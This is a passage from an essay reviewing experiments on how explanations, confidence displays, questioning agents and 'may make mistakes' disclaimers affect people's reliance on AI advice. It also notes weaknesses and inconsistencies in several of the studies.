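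Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared a wider range of designs in *Engaging with AI*. In their study, 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. Each participant answered alone, then after seeing only the AI's answer, and finally with one of six kinds of support. These were a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a request to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's, questions from the AI, and a chart of past performance.

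The bare answers did not help people tell good advice from bad. People corrected 42% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, but gave up 46% of their right answers when it was wrong.

It is harder to say which kind of support improved on this. According to the paper's abstract, confidence levels, text explanations and performance charts raised accuracy. According to its results section, confidence levels and visual explanations did, and the result for performance charts was borderline. The two sections agree only on confidence levels, and even that result needs repeating because each group had just 18 people.

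The designs that asked more of people did not reliably improve accuracy. People also rated the AI's questions lower than text explanations for ease and usefulness (3.9 compared with 5.4). The questions' effect on trust is unclear because the paper's text reports that they lowered it, but the results table lists the figures cited for that finding under the performance chart. The support came only after people had answered twice, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions that arrive before any advice.

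An assistant could go further and give no advice. In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) describe CASELy, which helps students reflect on difficult situations at university. After students write about a situation and receive automated feedback, the agent asks one question at a time, based on their words. Its instructions rule out recommendations and interpretations.

Only four students tried it, three with the questions and one without. The three rated the experience more highly than the fourth did, but nobody measured whether they made better decisions or relied on the system appropriately. One of them said that the agent "tells you that you think correctly", although its designers meant it not to judge. People may read a question as approval or as a hint. For example, if the drone software asked whether a device was installing an update, the operator would reasonably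 suspect that the answer mattered.

A question can still help as the baby's yellow alert did, by directing someone to evidence they had not considered. To test this, researchers could compare questions aimed at likely errors with equally long questions that only ask people to think again. If both worked equally well, the benefit would come from slowing people down.

### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

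Many chatbots display a constant notice that their answers may be wrong. This is an alert inside a conversation, but because it is always there, users cannot tell from it which answers to doubt.

A notice could still help someone who thinks errors are rarer than they are. The drone operator in an earlier example skipped a worthwhile check because an explanation had convinced her that errors were rare. A notice that corrected her estimate would lead her to check. It would not help a user who had no practical way to check.

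The most direct test is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. Everyone received a language model's answer with an explanation. For one group, every answer ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about the problem.

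The reminder reduced overreliance. It also helped people choose when to rely on the model in the logic task, but not in the other task, where it seems to have only made them more cautious. This may be because people can check a logical argument step by step, while an estimate of how many chickpeas fit in a row is hard to confirm by eye.

A classroom experiment suggests the same but is less informative. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 computer science students a GPT-4-based chatbot tutor for a database assignment. For about half of them, the tutor ended each reply by mentioning its limitations and telling them to check its accuracy.

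The tutor often explained the first question badly. After using it, students' average score on that question fell by 0.10 out of 1, but their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. About 42% of students who saw the disclaimer kept their first answer, compared with 36% of those who didn't see it. The researchers suggest that the disclaimer may have reduced overreliance. However, because so much of the advice was bad, a notice that made students ignore all advice would have looked just as helpful.

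Questionnaires about disclaimers can easily give misleading results. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short texts about money, health and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three positions or no disclaimer. Position did not reliably change how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.40 when it was in bold, so the question probably did not measure influence. A few participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest about its limits, which could raise trust, but the survey did not test whether they relied on the AI more.

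These experiments didn't test the notice over months of use, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns that a fixed notice may become less effective over time. One remedy it mentions is to show the notice only where errors are especially likely, which would make it work more like AI Consult's colours.
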